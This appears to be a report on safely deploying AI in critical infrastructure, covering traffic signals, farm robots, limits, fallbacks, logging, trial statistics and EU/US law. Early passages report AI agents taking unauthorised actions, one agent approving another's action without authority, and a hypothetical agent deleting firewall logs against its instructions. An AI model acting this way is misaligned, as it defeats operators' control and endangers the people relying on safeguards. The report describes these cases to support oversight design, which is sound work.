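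The point about verification is the stronger half of this argument. OpenAI had the July agents' full written reasoning and still missed the significance of the early signs. A city that buys an agent through a signal vendor may see only the agent's outputs. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra can support either side, because internal tests found the problem before release, but its maker had planned to sell the model within weeks.

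The two arguments mostly concern different systems. The first is right about a signal optimiser behind fixed limits, where a misspecified objective deserves nearly all the attention. It is less convincing for scheduling and fire inspection, even when the software is narrow, because no hardware limits constrain those decisions. The second argument becomes relevant once an agent can change something that other protections depend on, such as the objective, a limit or a record of completed work. It does not apply to an agent that only drafts explanations for an engineer, though such an agent can still mislead the engineer.

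An agent can take unauthorized actions without having an aim of its own. Anthropic reserves the term "agentic misalignment" for a model that pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model. Most of the conduct in the July and AISI incidents was overzealous pursuit of an assigned task. Either kind of behavior would put a worker beside a machine in the same danger, and a lock that the agent can't open would stop both.

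### One model at many sites

When a single model serves many sites, a fault that would be minor at one of them can overwhelm the people who have to respond. Suppose a city has 200 junctions and the AI system at each one fails on 1% of days, an average of two failures a day across the city. If the failures are independent, a crew that can deal with ten a day will get more than that about once in 400 years. If all 200 junctions share one model and always fail together, the average is the same, but the crew will face 200 failures in a day three or four times a year.

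A wrong objective is harder to detect than an equipment failure because the equipment keeps working. Every junction with the same objective makes pedestrians wait too long, and no alarm sounds. Every tractor with the same detector misses the same brown coat. An engineer might normally spot a fault by comparing sites, but these sites all share the fault, so none looks unusual.

The July incident is the closest evidence on how copies of a language model fail together, and it suggests that they don't all do so automatically. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents across several models, but only about 1,200 used the message board, usually when they were stuck on tasks they couldn't complete. An event that affects every infrastructure site at once, such as a heatwave or a software update, could therefore trigger the same bad response in many places after months of normal operation.

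Agents can also spread an error by communicating. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because its planned action seemed unauthorised. Another agent told it to go ahead, and it did, although neither had the authority to approve anything. A company whose plants each run an agent should check whether those agents can message each other, and whether one could mistake another's message for a manager's approval.

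A shared model lets its maker learn from every site and repair them all with one update, whereas a city with five products has five sets of faults to find. Buying from several vendors gives less protection than it seems to if their detectors were all trained on pictures of workers in orange vests. Using a second copy of the model to review the first one's plans is also unreliable, since it may make the same mistake.

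People may not be able to take over everywhere at the same time. Only 15% of respondents to a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026). Some of those respondents may be too optimistic if they have never tried it. Sites that plan to borrow one another's staff in an emergency would also find them busy, because a fault in a shared model would affect every site at once.

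## Setting limits and fallbacks around the AI system

A fixed limit, such as a minimum green time, protects against a dangerous command whatever its cause. The engineer setting such limits decides what the AI system may change, enforces bounds from outside the system and chooses the state the equipment enters if the system fails. The engineer then sets the thresholds that trigger this fallback, restricts the system's network access and sets up logging.

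The main official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which nine agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published in December 2025. The advice is voluntary.

### The levels of a control system

The agencies use the Purdue model, which sorts industrial devices and networks by how close they are to the physical process. The last column of the table below adds rough equivalents for traffic signals.

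| Level | What AI does there | Traffic equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0: sensors and actuators | Supplies data for training predictive models | Cameras and lamps |
| 1: local controllers | Small trained models spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state | The controller in the roadside cabinet |
| 2: supervision of one process | Models detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators | Software that coordinates one road |
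| 3: supervision of a whole site | Models predict maintenance needs and advise operators | The city's traffic centre |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Language models and agents improve workflows and analyse exported data | The planning office |

Predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. Traffic-R1, a language model that has chosen signal phases at ten Chinese junctions, therefore works closer to the equipment than language models usually do.

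CISA and ASD's ACSC write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings, and their definition of safety covers systems that automate traffic flow. This does not necessarily rule out letting a language model choose green times if the controller itself fixes the length of the yellow light, the crossing times and the longest wait, because the model's remaining choices then mostly affect delay.

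The agencies also want owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If a person had to approve every timing change, six junctions that each change every 90 seconds would need 240 approvals an hour, too many for anyone to consider carefully. For systems that update control logic themselves, the agencies suggest safety thresholds and other points at which a person steps in.

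Advice on language-model agents is stricter. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), six agencies from five of the same countries recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A city that followed this advice would not let an agent run its traffic signals.

### What the system may change

Suppose a city wants a narrow AI system to time the signals at six junctions along a main road. Each junction has a 90-second cycle, with 12 seconds for clearance and 78 seconds of green to divide between the main road and a side street. Cameras on all 24 approaches count vehicles, and the AI system uses the counts to propose each side street's green time for the next cycle.

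The system may change only that green time. It has no access to the cycle length, the clearance and crossing times, the limits or the fallback timetable. Fixing the cycle length sacrifices some efficiency, but it lets one junction return to its timetable while staying synchronised with neighbouring junctions.

Permissions should set these limits because instructions are much weaker. ASD's ACSC describes a hypothetical agent that installs security patches, with broad permission to write files. When someone asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. An instruction to leave the logs alone might not have stopped it, since agents may bypass instructions to achieve an objective.

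### Bounds outside the system

The controller in each cabinet accepts a side-street green only if it lasts 20 to 38 seconds and differs from the previous one by no more than 4 seconds. Pedestrians need the 20 seconds to cross the main road, and the upper limit leaves the main road at least 40 seconds. The designers build the same limits into the AI system, so a command that breaks them is a sign of a fault. The controller rejects such a command and uses the timetable's green for that cycle.

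A bound should be much simpler than the system it guards, so that engineers can test it completely. In whole seconds, there are 91 possible commands from 0 to 90 and 19 possible previous green times, which makes 1,729 combinations. A program can test them all in an instant. If each camera can report from 0 to 20 vehicles, the AI system's inputs have about 5 × 10^31 combinations, which is too many to test. A bound that complicated would itself need a safeguard.

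A bound also should not share the AI system's sensors. Suppose the AI system issues a dangerous command on one day in 100 and the bound is out of order on one day in 1,000. If these failures are independent, they coincide about once in 274 years. If the bound instead relies on the same cameras as the AI system, and a tenth of the dangerous commands come from camera faults that also disable it, those commands alone get through about once every 1,000 days, which is less than three years.

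The most dependable limits don't rely on sensors. For example, a traffic signal controller can enforce a minimum green time using only a clock. If a limit does need a sensor, it should work on a different principle from the sensors the AI uses. A tractor whose detection software uses cameras, for instance, can have a contact bumper. CISA and ASD's ACSC mention "alternative sensor output" as one check on AI that updates control logic, but they don't require separate sensors.

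ASD's ACSC recommends constraints that an AI agent can't override and a second agent that checks new tasks against policy. The second agent may catch a problem that no simple rule describes, but it can make the same mistakes as the first, so it should never replace the constraints.

### The state it fails into

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that every AI-enabled process should be able to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. The right fallback depends on the task. A driverless tractor should stop. Stopping a chemical batch halfway may create a new hazard, so a factory should continue with the last schedule that passed its feasibility checker. A fire department can return to a list of buildings ordered by the date of their last visit.

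Where conventional automation exists, it is usually a better fallback than manual work, since few organisations say they could fully sustain manual work for more than two days. Traffic signals have had such fallbacks for years. Under the 2012 model requirements in FHWA's *Arterial Management Program*, adaptive control stops when its equipment or a detector specified by the operator fails. The signals then follow a time-of-day plan or run in isolated free operation, in which each junction responds to its own detectors without coordination. If a junction has lost a detector, the time-of-day plan is safer because it doesn't need detectors.

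The later *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) takes a similar approach. It outlines the guidance that NIST, the US standards institute, plans to write on AI in critical infrastructure. Its examples include optimisers that keep working at a reduced level when something fails, while alerting supervisors, and robots with deterministic fail-safe controllers, which always respond to the same input in the same way.

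### Thresholds for the fallback

A fallback helps only if something triggers it in time. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to set their own thresholds for returning to non-AI systems. Their fictional example is a system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. Such a system could meet both targets and still miss a failure that injures someone, so owners also need thresholds based on safety.

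In the six-junction example, each approach still has an old wire loop that counts vehicles and reports only to the cabinet. The city might choose these thresholds:

| Trigger | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A camera and its loop disagree | One counts less than half as many vehicles as the other for three cycles in a row, and the higher count is at least 4 each time | The junction returns to its timetable |
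| Commands stop arriving | Two cycles without a command | The junction returns to its timetable |
| Commands break the limits | Three rejected commands in an hour | All six junctions return to their timetables until an engineer has reviewed the log |
| The fault spreads | Two junctions on their timetables at once | All six junctions return to their timetables |
| The fault clears | 20 normal cycles in a row and a technician's approval | The AI system resumes |

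Waiting for three cycles prevents false alarms. With 24 cameras and 960 cycles a day, the controllers make 23,040 comparisons daily. If a healthy camera and loop disagree by chance once in 1,000 comparisons, a one-cycle threshold would cause about 23 needless fallbacks a day. If chance disagreements were independent, three in a row would happen less than once a century. In practice, errors cluster, as when low sun dazzles a camera for 20 minutes, but the camera is then unreliable and the fallback is justified.

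The drawback is that the AI system can act on bad data for four and a half minutes, which is acceptable here because the bounds limit what it can do meanwhile. A tractor at 10 km/h would travel 750 metres in that time, so it has to stop as soon as its detection fails, even though this means more false alarms.

### Network access

CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer designs that push data out of the control network to the AI system and give the AI system no standing access to that network. Otherwise, an intruder who takes over the AI system, or its vendor's maintenance link, has a route to the equipment.

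In August 2026, US agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts, disguised as monitoring tools, against a series of Siemens industrial controllers, as Greig reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (2026). The attackers look for controllers exposed to the internet. Owners who give service companies remote access may not know that theirs are exposed, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs*.

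If an AI system only advises, the traffic network only has to send data out. A system that times signals must also get commands to the signal cabinets, and the city can tightly restrict that route. The AI system leaves its proposed green times on a server between the two networks, and each cabinet fetches one number per cycle, so nothing outside ever opens a connection to the cabinet. Because the cabinet checks each number against the bounds, an intruder who controlled the AI system could lengthen queues but could not shorten a crossing time.

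American guidance from April 2026 calls a similar arrangement "zones and conduits" (Jamison, 2026, *CISA, Federal Partners Release Zero Trust Guide for Operational Technology*). A zone is a group of equipment with the same protection, and a conduit is a controlled link between zones. This separation is especially useful for old equipment, which may not support modern security controls, a difficulty the US National Security Agency acknowledged in October (MeriTalk, *NSA Issues Zero Trust Guidance for Defense Operational Technology*).

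NCSC's *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, a British-led guide from January 2026, calls for owners to have a plan for isolating their equipment. In the example, the fallback provides most of that plan because the junctions return to their timetables within two cycles of losing the link. But if the cabinets also get the time over that link, they need another time source, or their clocks will slowly drift apart and the junctions will lose coordination.

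CISA and ASD's ACSC advise buyers negotiating a contract to keep control over when AI features are on or off, and to ask whether the product can work without a constant connection to its vendor.

### Logs of inputs and outputs

For each cycle, the log should record the camera and loop counts, the green time the AI system proposed, the green time the controller used and the reason for any difference. The proposed time matters because a bound can hide a fault in the system or its objective. If the system keeps proposing a 5-second side-street green, the street still gets at least 20 seconds and the junction looks normal, so the fault shows up only in the rejected proposals.

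Six junctions produce 5,760 records a day, or about a gigabyte a year at 500 bytes each. Agents are harder to log because, as ASD's ACSC warns, their long chains of reasoning produce large, repetitive records in which people struggle to find what matters. The same guidance advises giving agents no permission to write to logs and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. CISA and ASD's ACSC say the log should identify the AI system separately from people and other machines, so that investigators can tell who or what made a change.

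### A camera fails at rush hour

At 5:12 p.m., a truck splashes mud over the side-street camera at the fourth junction. About ten cars arrive there every cycle, and the AI system has been giving them 28 seconds of green, enough for 11 cars. The camera now detects no cars.

The AI system reduces the green to 24 seconds in the next cycle and then to the 20-second minimum. If a queue takes 3.7 seconds to start moving and each car then needs 2.1 seconds, nine cars get through in the first cycle and seven in each of the next two. Seven cars are still waiting when the third cycle ends. Pedestrians get their full 20 seconds in every cycle.

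By then the loop has counted nine, seven and seven vehicles while the camera has counted none. The controller alerts a technician and returns the junction to its timetable, which gives the side street 32 seconds of green. The 4-second limit on changes applies only to the AI system, so the longer green starts at once. Thirteen cars can now get through per cycle, and the backlog clears in three cycles. The other five junctions carry on as before.

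With a minimum green time but no fallback, the queue would grow by three cars a cycle and reach nearly 120 cars within an hour. If both were missing, the AI system could stop giving the side street a green light, and pedestrians would then be unable to cross the main road.

These thresholds still miss some faults. If a camera fails to count four cars in ten, its count never differs enough from the loop's to trigger the fallback, though an engineer who compares monthly totals in the log would find the fault. At 3 a.m. there may be too few cars for the test to work at all, but 20 seconds of green every cycle is then enough for all the cars on the side street.

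The city should test these limits and fallbacks before relying on them. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend starting on separate test equipment and adding real hardware later. Engineers could connect a cabinet controller to a simulated junction, cut off one camera's data and check that the junction returns to its timetable after three cycles.

### Whether tight limits remove the benefit

Vendors and operators can object that tight limits stop an AI system from doing what the old method could not, which is the reason to buy it. ASD's ACSC accepts some loss of these benefits, advising organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency until standards mature. The agencies give no measurements of the loss.

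Limiting how far the AI system can change signal timings probably loses little of the benefit on an ordinary day. Delay changes slowly near the best green time and faster further away. If the extra delay grows with the square of the distance from the best setting, a system allowed to move only halfway there still removes three-quarters of that delay. Boston measured worthwhile reductions from retiming that included changes as small as five seconds.

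Limits on the AI system cause more delay on unusual days. Suppose a stadium empties and the best green time for the side street is 56 seconds. The timetable gives 32 seconds and the limit is 38, so the AI system can make only a quarter of the change, which removes 44% of the extra delay. The city could raise the limit for those evenings. Since it knows the stadium's calendar, it could also switch to a plan engineers prepared in advance, and FHWA's model requirements provide for such conditions.

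Some of what a limit removes was never a real benefit, such as time that drivers save only because pedestrians wait longer.

The objection is strongest where the benefit comes from working closer to the danger. If a farm limits its driverless tractor to 2 miles per hour (3.2 km/h) so that it can stop for people, a field that takes 8 hours at 10 km/h will take 25 hours. That makes the tractor useless for many jobs, though an orchard sprayer that already works at 2 miles per hour loses nothing. The farm may do better to keep people out of the field and let the tractor work at full speed.

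Air traffic flow planning has the same problem. A more accurate forecast lets planners schedule closer to a sector's capacity, but a fixed cap on planned traffic would waste that gain. Traffic managers, not the AI system, should be able to raise the cap once the forecasts have proved accurate enough.

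## Judging whether the evidence and the law allow the handover

Fixed limits make an AI system's mistakes less dangerous, but owners need tests to learn how often it makes them. Testing should begin where a mistake does no harm and move towards live operation only as the results justify it. Owners also have to know which laws apply, because for several of these tasks the law requires very little evidence of safety.

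### From simulation to staged extension

A simulator can run a traffic controller through ten thousand rush hours overnight, including sensor failures that might occur on a real street once in a decade. Engineers can use it to find faults and reject bad systems quickly. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because the simulator contains only the hazards its builders thought of. If no simulated pedestrian ever crosses on red after a long wait, a controller that makes pedestrians wait a long time will look safe in every run.

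The next test is shadow operation on live data, which works very well for forecasts. If software predicts 18 aircraft in a sector at four o'clock, someone can count them then. It works less well for a signal controller. If the controller would have given a side street ten more seconds of green, the real queues still result from the old plan, so observing them doesn't reveal the effect of the extra time. With building rankings, the outcome stays unknown until an inspector visits, which is why nobody knows the condition of 856 of the properties that Paterson's fire-safety model recommended.

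In a limited trial, the system acts at a few sites while people stand ready to take over. The owner sees for the first time how drivers, workers or landlords respond to its decisions. But people watch a trial more closely than a full deployment. Engineers who check one junction's data every morning will catch faults that could go unnoticed for weeks across 200 junctions.

If the trial goes well, the owner can add sites or remove restrictions in stages. A driverless tractor might work first in empty fields, then near one trained person, then beside a harvest crew. Another thousand hours in an empty field would not prepare it to work beside the crew. Before each stage, the owner should write down which results would stop the expansion. The FAA expanded SMART nationwide without publishing any such threshold. After a major software update, the owner should return the system to simulation and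 shadow operation, since the earlier results came from a different version.

### The rule of three

Serious accidents are rare, so most trials end without one. The *rule of three* gives the most that a clean record can prove. Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability of getting through n hours without one is

P(no accidents) = e^(−rn)

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians commonly rule out any rate that would produce the observed record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out satisfies

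e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

With 95% confidence, therefore, the true rate is below 3/n.

For the 1,300 accident-free hours that Monarch reported, the upper bound on the accident rate is 3/1,300, or one accident in 433 hours. The record is therefore consistent with two accidents a year on a farm that runs such a tractor for 1,000 hours a year. The true rate may be far lower, but 1,300 hours are too few to show it. Lowering the bound to one accident in a million hours takes three million accident-free hours, or 1,000 tractors each working 1,000 hours a year for three years. A single accident raises the requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

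By the same arithmetic, the two 500-hour stages in Monarch's proposed rule would have tested very little. A tractor that averaged one accident every 1,000 hours would have a 37% chance of finishing both stages without an accident, and a tractor that averaged one every 5,000 hours would have an 82% chance.

In June 2022 the Association of Equipment Manufacturers sent California a list of larger records, which the trade publication Precision Farming Dealer (2022) summarised. Raven had run 18 farm machines for more than 8,000 hours, and Blue-White Robotics claimed more than 10,000 hours of safe operation. If all these hours and Monarch's were free of accidents and every machine were equally safe, the bound would be about one accident in 6,400 hours. Nola Kennedy, a member of the standards board, argued that California should use other makers' data instead of waiting for Monarch's trial to end.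 Pooling the data would have helped, but one company's record is weak evidence about another company's detector.

The association's best figures came from mining, where it said more than 900 automated trucks had travelled 90 million miles since 1994 without a "system-related" lost-time injury. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that would be 4.5 million hours, which would bound the rate at no more than one injury per 1.5 million hours. An industry can therefore accumulate enough experience. But mines keep the public out and train the people on site, and the figure depends on who decided which injuries were related to the system.

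The rule also requires that n include only hours in which the accident could have happened. Cal/OSHA pointed out in 2024 that Monarch's tractors ran in fields without workers. For the risk of running over a worker, n is therefore zero, and the rule gives no bound. Two members of the standards board, David Harrison and Laura Stock, had objected in 2022 that the trial's data could not be used to assess worker safety.

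Encounters are a better measure of testing than hours. If a tractor approaches a dummy 3,000 times and stops every time, we can be 95% confident that its chance of missing one is below 1 in 1,000. At 100 approaches a day, the test would take 30 days. The bound applies only to the conditions tested, so the test should include dummies that crouch or wear brown coats, as well as dust and low sun, all in realistic proportions.

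### Close calls

Close calls happen more often than accidents, so a short trial can measure them. Suppose a recorder logs an event whenever a person is nearer to a moving tractor than its stopping distance. If it logs 30 events in 3,000 hours, chance alone would usually not change that count by more than about 11 in either direction. If engineers then improve the detector and the count falls to 15 over the next 3,000 hours, the improvement is probably real, even though the accident count would most likely be zero in both periods.

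Fewer close calls don't guarantee fewer accidents, though. A tractor that brakes early for everyone standing up will have very few close calls, but if it can't recognise someone lying down, the first sign of the problem may be an injury. An owner therefore needs both the recorder and tests of the hardest cases.

Monarch's proposal created an incentive to hide close calls. A limit on the rate of close calls, measured by a recorder that the maker can't edit, would also remove much of that incentive.

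### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with one claim, divides it into smaller claims that engineers can test, and lists the evidence and assumptions behind each. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms since the 1990s, following the Piper Alpha disaster, which killed 167 people in 1988.

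Suppose a farm wants to show that its tractor will hit a worker less than once in a million hours. Its records show that somebody steps into the tractor's path about once in 100 hours. The detector misses nobody in 3,000 test approaches, so its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The tractor also stops when it senses a worker's radio vest, and this system works in all 300 of its tests, so its failure rate is below 1 in 100. If the two fail independently, both will fail in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters, or less than one collision in 10 million hours. These 3,300 tests support a claim that would otherwise take 30 million hours of driving.

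The result depends on everyone wearing a vest. If one person in ten doesn't, perhaps a child or a visitor, only the detector protects that person. The bound then worsens to about one collision in 920,000 hours, and the tractor no longer meets the target. This kind of argument is useful partly because it shows the farm what to fix. Here, keeping visitors out of the field would improve the bound more than another thousand tests of the vest.

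People who write a safety case usually want it approved, which can make them poor judges of it. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing 14 people. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway had weakened the preparation of its safety case. The owner should pay someone independent to look for gaps and reopen the case whenever an assumption changes.

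### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Many trials of AI systems compare results before and after installation. Three common problems can make a useless system look effective in these comparisons.

Cities often install a new device first at the junctions with the most crashes. Suppose 100 junctions are equally dangerous, with an average of six crashes a year each. In any one year, the ten junctions with the most crashes will average between 10 and 11 by chance alone. The following year, the same ten should average about six again, so a device that did nothing would appear to cut crashes by more than 40%. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*. A city can reduce the problem by comparing the junctions that got the device with others that had an equally bad year but didn't get it.

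Seasons can have a similar effect. A town that measures traffic delay in May and again in July, after schools close, will probably find less in July, whichever system controls the signals.

An outdated timing plan is also easy to beat. This may partly explain why Maureal's team found a much larger gain over an old fixed plan than a trial of max-pressure control showed over an optimised one. Engineers should therefore retime a junction by conventional means first and compare the AI system with the new plan. The cheap retiming may bring most of the benefit.

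### Switching the AI system on and off

A city can avoid these problems by alternating between the AI system and the retimed plan at the same junctions. It could pair each day of one week with the same day of the next, and toss a coin to decide which day in each pair gets the AI system. Weather, school terms and gradual growth in traffic then affect both about equally.

Suppose the average delay is 40 seconds per vehicle and typically varies by 5 seconds from one day to the next. If each method is used for 20 days, eight working weeks in total, the two averages will rarely differ by more than about 3 seconds by chance. A saving of 4 seconds, or 10%, would therefore be distinguishable from chance.

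Eight weeks is far too short to measure crashes, since a junction that averages six a year would have about one in that time. But the city could count drivers who run a red light, which caused most crashes at the junctions that Manchester, New Hampshire, studied. If 40 drivers a week run a red light at one junction, ten weeks on each method would produce about 400 cases per method, and chance alone would rarely make the two counts differ by more than 14%. The city should also record how long pedestrians wait during the same trial.

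This design misses slow effects. Drivers may take weeks to learn that a road has become faster, and the extra traffic may then cancel the gain. A better-timed junction can also send more cars into the next one. Switching whole roads and using longer periods addresses these problems, but makes the trial longer.

Some systems aren't suited to tests that switch them on and off. A fire department, for example, can't undo an inspection. It can instead assign buildings or districts at random, as Washington did when it tested its fire-risk model.

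### The EU's high-risk category

The law may not require strong evidence. The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to *high-risk* systems. Their providers, usually the companies that develop them, must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

A system can enter the category by serving a listed purpose, such as acting as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The other way is to be a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under existing EU law. The duties for listed purposes were due to apply in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for products will apply from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers blamed delays to technical standards and to the national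 bodies that will enforce the rules.

| Use in the EU | Likely position under the AI Act | When AI duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| AI that changes signal timings for a road authority designated as critical | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| AI that only analyses road traffic | Not high-risk | No date |
| AI for air traffic flow planning | Left to aviation law | No fixed date |
| AI that detects people for a field robot | High-risk if machinery law requires third-party assessment, with detailed duties in machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
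| Factory scheduling | Usually not high-risk | No date |
| Ranking buildings for inspection | Probably not high-risk | No date |

Systems on the market before these dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption also covers new units of an existing model. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A city that buys a signal controller in 2027 should get the vendor to promise in the contract that the controller will meet the requirements by then.

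### Whether a traffic optimiser is a safety component

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights is high-risk, but a platform that analyses traffic without directly triggering changes is not. A tool like Google's Green Light, whose suggestions Boston's engineers enter by hand, would therefore probably not be high-risk. A product that sends a plan to the traffic lights once an engineer clicks "approve" probably would be, because the Commission says human involvement does not change a system's purpose.

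The controller is high-risk only if it is used by a road authority or operator that the national government has identified as critical. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls the infrastructure category a "narrow gateway". The same product can therefore be high-risk in one city but not in another, and vendors may not know which customers have been identified as critical. The European Commission suggests that critical operators can demand compliance in their contracts without revealing their status. Any other city could also demand compliance in its contracts.

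It is less clear how a system built to reduce delay can be a safety component. The Commission's draft excludes infrastructure software that only optimises performance, yet it includes AI that adjusts traffic lights. Under the European Union's July amendment, a component has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks. But the definition still includes components that don't meet this test if their failure endangers people or property.

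A vendor could argue that its optimiser exists to cut delay and that the conflict monitor in the cabinet prevents dangerous failures. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) does tell assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. A pedestrian's lawyer could reply that a conflict monitor doesn't stop a controller from keeping people waiting until they cross on red. The failure test matters more in other cases. For example, the draft's part on products treats software that makes a household gas appliance more efficient as a safety component if its failure could cause a carbon monoxide leak, fire or explosion.

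The Commission wrote these drafts before the July amendment. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). A cautious buyer would treat any controller that can change traffic lights as high-risk.

Even then, the law does not require anyone other than its maker to test a traffic signal controller. Among the listed purposes, independent assessment currently applies only to biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces. Because the maker assesses its own product, its declaration of conformity does not replace a trial.

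Air traffic systems fall under aviation law instead. The July amendment requires the European Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed aviation rules for AI safety components. A planning tool like SMART might not count as a safety component. The Commission says software that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid is not high-risk, because it has no direct link to the potential harm, even though its errors can affect the grid's stability. A regulator could reason the same way about a traffic forecast, although a bad forecast can overload a controller.

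### Field robots and factory software

The EU's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to a legislative update by AREA (2026), a European association of refrigeration and air-conditioning contractors. The regulation covers field robots, while conventional tractors mostly fall under separate vehicle-approval rules. An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles. A remote supervisor may restart it only if they can see where it is moving, directly or through a camera.

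The European Union originally meant the AI Act's duties to apply directly to AI in machinery. In July 2026 it removed most of them and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The change spares manufacturers from following two overlapping laws. As a result, though, for about 18 months a new field robot will have to meet the general machinery rules without a full equivalent of the AI Act's duties, such as those on training data.

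The requirements will apply only to AI that counts as high-risk, which depends partly on whether machinery law requires third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation requires it for safety systems with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. This phrase may not cover a person detector that stops learning before it leaves the factory, so a farm that wants an independent assessment may have to request one.

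The July amendment also allows member states to authorise real-world tests of AI in machinery, under a framework that protects the people involved. This could give European manufacturers a lawful way to collect the kind of data that California's operator rule makes hard to obtain. Buyers should check the current text, because a separate European Commission proposal, reproduced in Council of the European Union (2026), would amend the Machinery Regulation again, on digitalisation and common specifications.

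Factory scheduling software mostly falls outside these laws because it is not part of a machine and factories are not on the AI Act's infrastructure list. It could be high-risk under the act's employment category if it assigns tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or personal characteristics. A scheduler that gives the fastest worker the heaviest shifts might qualify, but one that only decides the order of jobs would not. EU limits on working hours and workplace safety rules apply whichever software made the schedule.

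### Ranking buildings under EU law

The AI Act's high-risk category for law enforcement concerns criminal offences. A European Commission draft excludes administrative compliance checks and systems that map risk by location. The draft's closest example to fire inspection is customs software that flags goods likely to break food-safety or environmental rules, and this software is not considered high-risk. The same reasoning would exclude most systems that rank buildings for fire inspection, although the draft's examples don't settle the matter.

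The answer could change if the software ranked people instead of buildings. Suppose a country treats chaining an exit shut as a crime, and its police use software to predict which landlords will do it, based on their debts and past offences. That would be profiling individuals for law enforcement, which is high-risk. A fire department's system that scores buildings by age, use and past violations is much less likely to fall into that category.

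As a result, an AI system that controls the fire alarm in a cloud computing centre can be classed as high-risk because it has a direct safety function. A system that decides whether anyone checks the alarm in a boarding house probably isn't, even though more people may sleep there. A city can close this gap with its own rules, such as random inspections and a maximum time between visits.

### The position in the United States

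As of October 2026, the United States has no general federal law that sorts AI systems by risk. Legal duties come from older laws about the task and depend on who does the work.

The White House budget office's memorandum on high-impact AI binds federal agencies such as the FAA, but not cities such as Boston. Cities and states follow national standards for traffic signals, including the length of the yellow light, and these apply whether an engineer or an algorithm chose the timing.

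In 2022, staff of the Cal/OSHA Standards Board found that federal workplace rules do not specifically address driverless farm equipment. California's regulations for autonomous vehicles on public roads do not cover farm machines on private land. In most states, a farmer can therefore use a driverless tractor without first proving to a regulator that it detects people; California's operator rule is the main exception.

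Federal rules require factory employers to isolate a machine from its power source before maintenance and to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards. An employer can't excuse a violation by showing that software scheduled too little time to isolate the power. Building inspections depend on state and local law, such as Washington's act on ranking rental housing.

### Who answers for harm

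Complying with these rules does not settle who pays when someone gets hurt. The maker may be responsible for a defective product, the operator for using it carelessly, and a public authority for neglecting a duty. More than one of them can be liable for the same accident.

Suppose a driverless sprayer injures a worker in a brown coat. If the sprayer failed to detect the worker because its training images showed only workers in orange vests, the main claim is against the maker. If the farm had switched off the detector to avoid false stops, the claim against the farm is stronger. In the United States, workers' compensation usually pays the injured employee but prevents a lawsuit against the employer, though the employee can still sue the maker.

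The EU has made such claims easier. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show a defect, the damage and a link between them, but does not have to prove negligence. A court can presume a defect if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the maker's control can become liable as its manufacturer, which could include a dealer who rewrites a tractor's software after its maker closes.

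Claims in the United States depend on state law, and courts have differed over whether software alone is a product. Public authorities also have special protection. In many states, people can't sue a city over a policy choice such as a reasonable signal-timing plan, but they may be able to sue if the city knew that a signal was faulty and didn't fix it. Similarly, under federal law, people can bring a claim against the government over an air traffic controller's negligent instruction, but not over a discretionary policy decision. Courts have rarely had to decide how these rules apply to a bad AI forecast.

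Approving an AI system's output does not automatically make a person responsible for it or release the vendor from responsibility. If an engineer approves a timing plan because the software hid a bad input, the vendor may still be at fault. Logs can show where the mistake occurred, so before signing the contract, a buyer should secure the right to keep and inspect them and agree clearly with the vendor on who pays for which failures. Such an agreement can divide the cost between buyer and vendor, but it can't take away an injured person's claim.

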